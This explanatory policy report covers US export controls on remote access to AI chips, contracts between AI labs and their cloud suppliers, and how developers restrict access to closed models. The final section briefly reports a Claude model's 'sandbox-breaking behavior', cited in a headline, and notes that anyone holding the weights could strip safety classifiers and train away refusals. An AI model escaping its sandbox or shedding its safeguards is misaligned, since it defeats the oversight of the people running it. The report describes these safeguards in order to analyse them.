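- The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to require licences for remote use of controlled chips and to punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not cleared the Senate by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It lapses if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.
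- The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes its sponsors as saying that companies need legal clarity before they report.
- The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way of confirming where they are.

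A location check can work by timing a chip's reply to a message from a server at a known place. The chip signs the reply with a key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message left, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer unless someone has extracted the key. This would help to find smuggled chips, but it would not stop a customer in Shenzhen from using a chip that is in Malaysia, as its papers state.

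### The November 2026 rule

BIS issued its own rule on remote access before Congress acted. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until January. It requires a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Connected data centres that share work count as one. The threshold is low enough that 758 H100s exceed it, as do 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's large server racks with 72 B200s each, according to National Law Review.

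The rule also applies after delivery. A data centre that bought chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents too many of them to a Chinese company. Operators that provided such access before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Those without a licence by then face restrictions on future exports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threat is serious because data centres have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

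Chip sellers do much of the checking. They must obtain the data centre's records on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers intermediaries, such as a non-Chinese customer that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

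BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. A rule of October 2023 requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now reads those words to include a Chinese company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two tests cover different arrangements. An operator with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese company provides 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new threshold, but 60% of its capacity, which is over the one-half limit. An operator with 100,000 H100s that rents 1,000 to the same company provides only 1% of its capacity but 15.8 million TPP, which is over the new threshold.

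BIS's claim about earlier deals is shaky. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not mention computing services, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements on those deals contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions the legal basis for parts of the new rule. A court might ask why BIS pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and then issued the rule without them. Meanwhile, few companies will want to be the test case. Nvidia had already told customers that it would not sell to anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, ABP Live reports, citing CNBC.

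The rule deliberately permits some rentals. It exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips to choose videos for its users, as long as the same chips do not generate any. The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there were never exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s in an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia, but not in the same company's data centre in Texas. However, American courts and investigators can easily reach a provider in Texas.

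The same package requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except those to its government and certain approved companies. The diffusion rule would have set limits in advance for most of the world, while its replacement leaves most countries free of them and gives BIS discretion over a few. This discretion also lets the US government offer access to chips in negotiations.

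### What a cloud provider can see and do

All rules on rented computing depend on the company that runs the data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes four roles that governments could give these companies. As securers, they protect the data centre and their customers' models and data from theft and attack. As record keepers, they record who their customers are and how much computing each one uses, and can share this with authorities under agreed conditions. As verifiers, they check whether a customer's account of its activity matches what happens on the machines. As enforcers, they limit or end service to customers who break the rules.

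The November rule requires foreign data centres to keep records for chip sellers. It also makes them enforce the threshold for BIS, since they lose chip supplies if they don't keep Chinese customers under it. The rule requires much less verification. An operator has to know who owns a customer, but it needs to know what the customer does with the chips only to detect an intermediary or to claim the exemption for recommender systems.

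A provider that rents out bare machines can see who pays, which chips the customer uses and for how long, how much power the chips draw and how much data moves between them. It does not normally see the customer's code, training data or model, and customers with valuable secrets insist on this. It can often infer the type of work from patterns in chip use and data traffic. Training keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic among them. Running a model for users creates a load that rises and falls with the time of day and needs less traffic between separate groups of chips. But a scientific simulation can look much like training, and the provider cannot tell from power readings whether a model is meant for protein research or cyberattacks.

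Regulators often use the size of a training run as a trigger for duties because a provider can estimate it from such records. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed manages about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The common thresholds then come to:

| Threshold | What it triggers | H100 chip-days | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | Indicative sign of a general-purpose model in EU guidelines | 2,900 | 7 hours |
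| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 289,000 | 29 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Report to the US government under Executive Order 14110, until its revocation | 2.9 million | 289 days |

At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes 2.9 million chip-days costs about $139 million. Any provider would notice a customer that large, but would find it harder to tell whether the run crossed the threshold. If the chips reached only 20% of their peak, the same chip-days would produce 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the threshold. At 50%, they would produce 1.25 × 10²⁶. If the customer used 8-bit numbers, the true figure could be up to twice as high. The provider would have to ask the customer, and could check the answer only against its own records.

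A customer can also spread its experiments and training stages over three cloud companies, so that none of them sees the total. If it starts from a model that someone else has published, most of the computing was done before it rented any chips. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that rules based on the size of training runs also miss the removal of safeguards from a finished model, because this takes a negligible amount of computing.

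By the same arithmetic, a Chinese company renting 757 H100s, just under BIS's limit, would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. In one year it could reach about 9.5 × 10²⁴, slightly less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s for the full training of V3, the model it published in December 2024. On 757 chips of the same speed, this would take about five months. The limit therefore rules out training a 2026 frontier model in a single foreign data centre, but allows a final run like that of a leading open-weight model from two years earlier.

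### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Gomes cites figures that count machines by location, whoever owns them, and give China about 15% of the performance of known AI clusters and the United States about three-quarters. These figures come from an incomplete list of large machines as of 2025. Neither count includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Chips that Chinese companies had obtained legally would provide only about three-fifths.

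Chinese factories have not filled the gap so far, although the public figures are old. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, which Huawei's chips of the time did not, together they would have made up 1% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Kessler was defending his own agency's controls, but the true number would have to be many times higher to change this conclusion. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's chips have since improved in performance and that its manufacturing partners now turn out a larger share of usable ones.

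Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's range is so wide that illegal chips could be a minor supplement to China's legal stock or larger than all of it. Prosecutors have documented only a small part of the trade. Gomes describes one network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 apiece. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest training on Blackwell chips. These patterns cannot show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia at a time when BIS did not block such deals.

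Chinese developers say that the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said after the November 2026 rule that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Executives who want more chips have a reason to say this, but they would also rather tell their shareholders and government that all is well, so the admission deserves some weight.

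Supporters argue that the controls give the United States more time. A company short of chips has to choose between running experiments, training models and serving users, while its American competitors widen their lead in computing. The bank Jefferies estimated that the November rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the following year by $44 billion to $62 billion, The Vanguard USA reports. At a little under $50,000 per Blackwell chip, $44 billion would buy about 900,000 chips. That is more than 2 million H100-equivalents, twice what Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. The estimate presumably includes some sales to non-Chinese customers in the newly restricted countries, but it suggests that renting had become a main source of computing for Chinese companies. Kress said the rules would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting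 for the chips. If so, the government can deny China these chips at little cost to Nvidia as long as demand exceeds supply.

DeepSeek's R1 model is weaker evidence against export controls than it is usually taken to be. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and claimed that it rivaled the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. Gomes takes this as proof that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models. But R1 was built on V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to fit a gap in the 2022 rules. Chips also last for years, so a control shows its full effect only when developers need to replace the chips they have or add many more. R1 does show that good engineering can make up for some missing chips, but American labs can copy published methods and run them on larger clusters, so this narrows their lead less than it first seems.

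Critics also say the controls lead China to replace American chips with its own sooner. Chinese technology companies preferred Nvidia and had little reason to buy Huawei's worse chips before the controls. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials came to think that selling the H200 while holding back newer chips could slow China's push for independence in chips. The fall in China's share of Nvidia's revenue, from 26% in 2021 to under 8% in the first nine months of 2025, offers some support for the critics' argument. However, according to Asianet Newsable, Nvidia's sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, so Chinese customers kept buying American chips for as long as they legally could.

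The H200 case is evidence against the idea that sales would slow China's substitution of domestic chips. The H200 was much better than the chips Chinese industry could supply in quantity, yet Beijing told companies to hold back, and officials considered tying imports to purchases of domestic chips. This suggests that Beijing wants its own chip industry whether or not Washington sells. Beijing may have learned this from the bans, and a country that has lost its supply once may not rely on it again. If so, lifting the controls now would not undo the effect. Substitution is also limited by controls on chipmaking equipment, a constraint that money cannot quickly remove. Without the most advanced machines, Chinese factories produce fewer usable chips per wafer.

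The controls also risk Chinese retaliation. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule appeared, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It nevertheless extended the suspension of its ban on gallium exports to the United States until 27 January 2027. Beijing can let that suspension lapse whenever it chooses. The Straits Times notes that China's minerals controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

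Gomes raises a different concern, that restrictions make activity harder to monitor. A Chinese company that rents chips in a commercial data centre leaves records of its identity and use. If it can no longer rent, it may turn to smuggled chips or to Huawei's, whose use American authorities cannot monitor. The operator can also cut off a customer who rents, whereas nobody can take back an H200 once it is in Shenzhen. On this view, Washington should have favoured rentals over sales, but in 2026 it licensed sales of chips and then restricted rentals. The counterargument is that the power to cut off a customer is worth little if the operator is a small foreign company that depends on its Chinese customer and has no wish to use that power. BIS could still monitor some renting, because it reviews applications under the new rule case by case and can attach conditions on records and use to the licences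 it grants.

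## Contracts between labs and the companies that supply their computing

American labs need no export licence for chips they rent at home, but how much computing power they get, and on what conditions, depends on contracts with a few cloud companies. Several of these companies also own shares in the labs and develop competing models. The companies keep most of the terms secret. The fullest account is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust agency. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The report anonymises much of the information they provided, so it is often unclear which partnership a term belongs to. It does not assess whether any of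 the terms broke the law.

### What the contracts contain

By early 2025 Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return the cloud companies received equity or a claim on profits, and reportedly a share of revenue. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carry no votes, but a supplier can have influence without voting rights. Microsoft, for example, had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and at least one partnership entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions.

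Much of the money returns to the investor, because the lab promises to spend a minimum amount on the investor's cloud. In September 2023 Anthropic reportedly committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, as much as Amazon was offering to invest. The FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose it costs Amazon 60 cents to provide a dollar's worth of computing. Amazon pays $4 billion for its shares in Anthropic, gets $4 billion back in fees and spends $2.4 billion providing the service. The shares therefore cost it $2.4 billion, provided it could not have sold the same computing time to someone else. For the lab, the investment works much like cloud credits, which it can spend with only one company.

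At least one cloud company has publicly described its investment in a lab and the lab's spending commitment as separate. Internal documents suggest that several companies see them as linked. One document lists the chance of a large cloud commitment as the first reason for the partnership. According to another, the risk was small because the company could resell the computing time or use the machines itself if the lab ran out of money.

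Exclusivity clauses restrict where a lab may buy computing or sell its models. Parity clauses are milder and require the lab to treat its partner's cloud no worse than its own service. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own API (application programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model) before the model was available on the partner's cloud. It also could not reserve a better version for its own customers. Cloud companies want such clauses because they resell the labs' models and would soon lose business customers to a lab that offered them better service directly.

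A licence to the lab's technology protects the cloud company if the partnership ends. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." Such a licence reduces the lab's leverage by giving the cloud company a good alternative to the deal.

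Cloud companies also learn a lot about the labs' business. One received weekly revenue figures for its partner, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A supplier with this information enters the next negotiation knowing how urgently the lab needs more chips.

A lab may need a long time to leave its cloud provider. OpenAI reportedly had to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, under the companies' July 2019 agreement, and changes in its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. A lab that has written software for Amazon's or Google's own chips also has to rewrite part of it to use other chips.

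### How OpenAI's models reached Amazon's cloud

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, and the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. OpenAI could not go elsewhere if Microsoft delivered chips late, while Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and so had much less to lose if the partnership ended. But the arrangement depended on Microsoft keeping up with OpenAI's growth, and in July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was short of AI capacity.

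In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order first, but could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. This gave OpenAI an alternative whenever Microsoft ran short of chips. OpenAI was still worse off than if it could choose freely, because other cloud companies have less reason to prepare a bid if Microsoft can take over the order. Microsoft also kept its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API.

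A new agreement in October 2025 gave OpenAI more freedom to choose its computing suppliers. As part of it, Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI (2025) reported that Microsoft received about 27% of the company, worth roughly $135 billion, and gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI could now buy computing from anyone, but it also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

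Microsoft, too, could now do more without OpenAI. It extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including the weights, through 2032. It also won the freedom to work alone or with other partners on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The following month it announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity.

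In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. But AWS still could not host OpenAI's ordinary API. On the day of the deal, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Azure remained the exclusive host of "stateless" APIs, in which each request must contain everything the model needs because the service stores nothing between requests. Even stateless requests that came through Amazon would run on Azure. AWS became the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses, but OpenAI would continue to host Frontier on Azure.

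On 27 April 2026 Microsoft announced an amended agreement that lets OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) notes that Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud. The next day Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said Amazon would offer OpenAI's models to its customers, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). The amendment allowed OpenAI to offer its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on AWS in September, which neither the October restructuring nor Amazon's investment would have made possible.

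| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Microsoft has first refusal | OpenAI may buy from anyone | No change |
| Sale of models through the API | Azure only | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, but Azure normally gets products first |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2030 | Exclusive until AGI, with rights through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
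| Revenue share | Each pays the other | Continues until experts verify AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a cap |

OpenAI gained the most leverage from the April amendment. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had complained in a memo that month that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers. Many of them already use AWS, and OpenAI can now sell to them there even if it is in a dispute with Microsoft. Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue, and it receives OpenAI's payments regardless of OpenAI's progress towards AGI.

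Microsoft still earns so much from OpenAI that it can't easily threaten to stop supplying it. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI, almost 11% of its revenue, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft did not say how much of this was payment for cloud services and how much was its share of OpenAI's revenue. TechCrunch puts that share at 20%, though neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has confirmed the figure. At the end of 2025, OpenAI also accounted for about $281 billion, or 45%, of the $625 billion that customers had contracted to pay Microsoft in future.

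### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic has relied on both Amazon and Google for computing since 2023, and in 2026 it also turned to SpaceX, a direct competitor. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold growth. Customers were running into usage limits. Anthropic had already ordered large amounts of capacity, but the investor newsletter markmancapitalinsight estimated in *Anthropic Just Signed A Compute Deal With Elon Musk's SpaceX* (2026) that none of it would be ready for another six to twelve months. SpaceX could provide more than 300 megawatts at its Colossus 1 data centre within a month.

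SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2, so it gave up little by renting out the older site. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total. The companies have since enlarged the deal. In a November filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said the deal could total $120.5 billion and that it expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

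The total overstates how firmly the two companies are committed to each other. The first non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave with 90 days' notice. From then on, Anthropic is committed at any time to only about three months' payments, or $9.3 billion, and is assured of only three months' supply. Losing Anthropic would also hurt SpaceX. One customer, reportedly Anthropic, brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another ten gigawatts, but Anthropic has not announced such an order.

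CoinGape's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay SpaceX Up to $84.5 Billion for Compute* describes an earlier draft of the filing, in which Anthropic's commitments came to at least $518 billion. They included $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft and $161.2 billion in equipment leases with Broadcom. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* indicates that Anthropic made nearly all of these commitments within 11 months. Stanciuc's (2026) *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* reports that Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta, a cloud company that had launched a week earlier.

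No single supplier accounts for a third of the $518 billion, so none can shut Anthropic down alone. The commitments are less spread out by type of chip. Anthropic has ordered Google's TPUs from Broadcom before, and if the leased equipment also consists of TPUs, Google and Broadcom together account for about 53% of the commitments. A serious fault or production delay in TPUs would then affect both suppliers. Many of the contracts are also hard to cancel, which secures Anthropic's supply but makes a threat to take its business elsewhere less credible.

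### What a second and third supplier are worth

In a hypothetical case, a lab uses three gigawatts of data-centre capacity and earns $1 billion a month from each gigawatt after rent. A supplier then withholds one gigawatt, and the lab needs 18 months to replace it.

If a single supplier provides all three gigawatts and withholds one, the lab loses 1 × 18 = 18 gigawatt-months, or $18 billion. The supplier could also withhold the other two, which would raise the loss to 3 × 18 = 54 gigawatt-months, or $54 billion. The lab has to consider that possible loss whenever the supplier makes a demand.

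Now suppose that three suppliers provide one gigawatt each, and that after three months the two remaining suppliers can each find another 0.2 gigawatts. The lab is short of one gigawatt for three months and of 0.6 gigawatts for the next fifteen:

3 × 1 + 15 × 0.6 = 12 gigawatt-months, or $12 billion.

The supplier can threaten at most $12 billion, because it has nothing more to withhold. That maximum would be $18 billion if the other suppliers had no spare capacity. Most of the lab's protection therefore comes from dividing its capacity among suppliers, even when all of them are sold out.

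The loss looks just as large in research. Based on OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, a gigawatt powers roughly 0.92 million H100-equivalents. Over 18 months, that would provide about 500 million chip-days, enough for some 35 training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The result depends heavily on the replacement time. Eighteen months is close to the time OpenAI's move to Azure took, but xAI, the Musk company that SpaceX later acquired, built Colossus 1 in 122 days, according to The Tech Capital (2026). If a lab could replace all its computing in four months, a complete cut-off by its only supplier would cost just $12 billion. In other cases 18 months is too short, since a new site may wait years for power. Having three suppliers helps less if the lab's software runs on only one kind of chip, and it does not help at all if a government orders all three to stop supplying the lab.

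### When the supplier is also an investor

Nvidia sells chips to the cloud companies and also owns shares in the labs that rent them. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI put at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems into operation. In February 2026 it instead committed $30 billion to the OpenAI funding round in which Amazon promised its $50 billion. Nvidia also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, alongside Microsoft.

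Critics call this circular financing. Nvidia's money goes to a lab, which pays a cloud company, which buys Nvidia's chips. Part of Nvidia's revenue is then its own money, and demand for chips may look stronger than it is. Anthropic's accounts show the risk. In 2025 it had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, and it ended the year with about $20 billion in cash and short-term investments. Since then it has promised its suppliers more than $500 billion. If its growth stalls, several of those suppliers will lose a large customer and part of their investment in it at the same time. But investors' money does not explain all of the demand, since Anthropic turned to SpaceX because paying customers wanted more than it could serve.

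Circular financing also weakens a supplier's threat to cut off a lab, because a supplier that owns part of the lab shares its losses. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24% by September 2026. If a cut-off reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, Microsoft would lose $24 billion on its shares, on top of the lost sales. Such a stake protects a lab from arbitrary demands, but it also gives the supplier a reason not to insist on a safety measure that would delay a profitable model.

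Labs without such an investor may find it harder to get chips. In 2023 one cloud company wrote, in a document the FTC obtained, that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips briefly and could not commit to long contracts. Nvidia said in 2025 that its investments would not affect how it supplied other customers, but outsiders can't check this from its published sales figures.

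### Safety conditions and cut-offs

A supplier could use its leverage to demand that a lab test a model for longer or hold it back. None of the cloud companies in these partnerships is publicly known to have done so. This is only weak evidence that none has, since the contracts are mostly secret and a private threat might never come to light. A supplier with a concern can also go to the government, as Amazon did over Anthropic's model Fable 5 in 2026.

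The published terms of the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI include two conditions that sound like safety measures. Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI come with "appropriate safety guardrails", and OpenAI may release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria. The announcement does not define the guardrails or the criteria. Both conditions concern the use or release of models, and the announcement does not link either to the supply of chips.

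Musk came closer to setting a safety condition on computing power when, after the Colossus 1 deal became public, he wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic, because Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. The contract may contain no such clause. In the description that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX told investors only that either party may end the contract with 90 days' notice.

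Even without a safety clause, however, Musk could make a safety demand once the non-cancellable periods are over, and give notice if Anthropic refused. SpaceX would then lose $3.1 billion a month until it found another customer. SpaceX also has a competing lab, so Anthropic could not easily tell whether such a demand was about safety or about slowing down a rival.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because of how the unit had used them. The Guardian and two partner outlets had reported in August that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and it opened a review. It said it had found support for the reporting in its own business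 records and had not looked at the customer's data.

Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the project, and it continued to provide other services to the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article. It also reported, citing intelligence sources, that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

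## How developers decide who may use a closed model

The developer of a closed model can decide who uses it and for what, because a company that loses access cannot take the model with it. By contrast, when Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, the unit could still move its recordings to another cloud. Developers exercise this control in stages, starting with the terms a customer accepts and ending with closing the account.

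### From the terms of use to the closed account

Usage terms forbid uses such as attacking computer systems, and usually also forbid training a competing model on the model's answers. The terms alone cannot stop a customer from breaking them. Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026).

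OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies controlled by owners from a country it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in such countries. As under the US chip controls, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. Anthropic argued that such companies may have to share data with their governments' intelligence services, and that they could use Claude for military purposes or to develop competing models. The rule works only if Anthropic knows who owns a customer, and an employee with a personal account may still get through.

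An identity check ties an account to a person or organisation that the developer has approved. But the server checks only login details, so a thief can get in with a stolen password. Since 1 September 2026, individuals in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, have had to use a hardware key, a small device that must be present at login, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Members of the lowest tier of Anthropic's equivalent programme have until 15 December to adopt login methods that resist phishing and to stop using API keys, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026). An API key is a string of characters that anyone who sees it can copy.

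Developers can also offer the same model with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) block most biology research and high-risk security tasks, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). An older Claude model answers the blocked requests. Only approved customers can use Mythos, which has fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. These blocks also affect legitimate programmers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking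 behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and says the protection is just as strong.

Rate limits cap how much one account can use. They mostly ration scarce computing power. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a suspension, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and then had to buy credits. The limits also slow automated attacks that need a huge number of requests, though attackers can get around them by opening more accounts.

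Monitoring can catch an attacker who splits a break-in into steps that each look innocent, but only if the developer keeps records. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out a 30-day default for keeping Mythos users' data. Some business customers have contracts under which Anthropic stores nothing, and eligible members of the verification programme may keep those terms for now. Anthropic plans to replace this exception with automated monitoring of data that stays in the customer's own systems. If a developer finds a breach of its rules, it can close the account, which ends the user's access immediately.

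All of these safeguards depend on requests passing through a server that the developer or a trusted host controls. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the classifiers, keep no records and train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer could not cut them off by closing an account.

### When another company resells the model

A cloud company that hosts a closed model usually keeps the weights on its own servers, so the developer has to trust it to protect them and enforce the access restrictions. The developer can still decide who gets access. For example, US public-sector security teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work, since November 2026. Amazon provides the servers, but customers apply through Anthropic's programme, according to the company's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders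 can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

A developer has less power when the host has its own rights to the model. Microsoft's licence covers the weights of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not cut off Microsoft just by closing its account and would have to rely on the contract and the courts.

A reseller can also come between the developer and the model's users. Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers, bought access from OpenAI under a single contract and passed it on to its own customers. OpenAI then had one large customer instead of many individual programmers, and relied on Cursor to apply OpenAI's rules to them. OpenAI says it typically uses custom contracts with large partners for this reason. Programmers who connect their own API keys to the editor become the developer's direct customers again.

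### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, but withheld the model from the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar models. The named launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

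In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They were in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and have code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It made these judgements itself, and organisations had spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

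By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Some participants later reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst reviewed eight systems in twelve days. The firm says this work would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners. A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and Anthropic says verifying and patching are the bottleneck.

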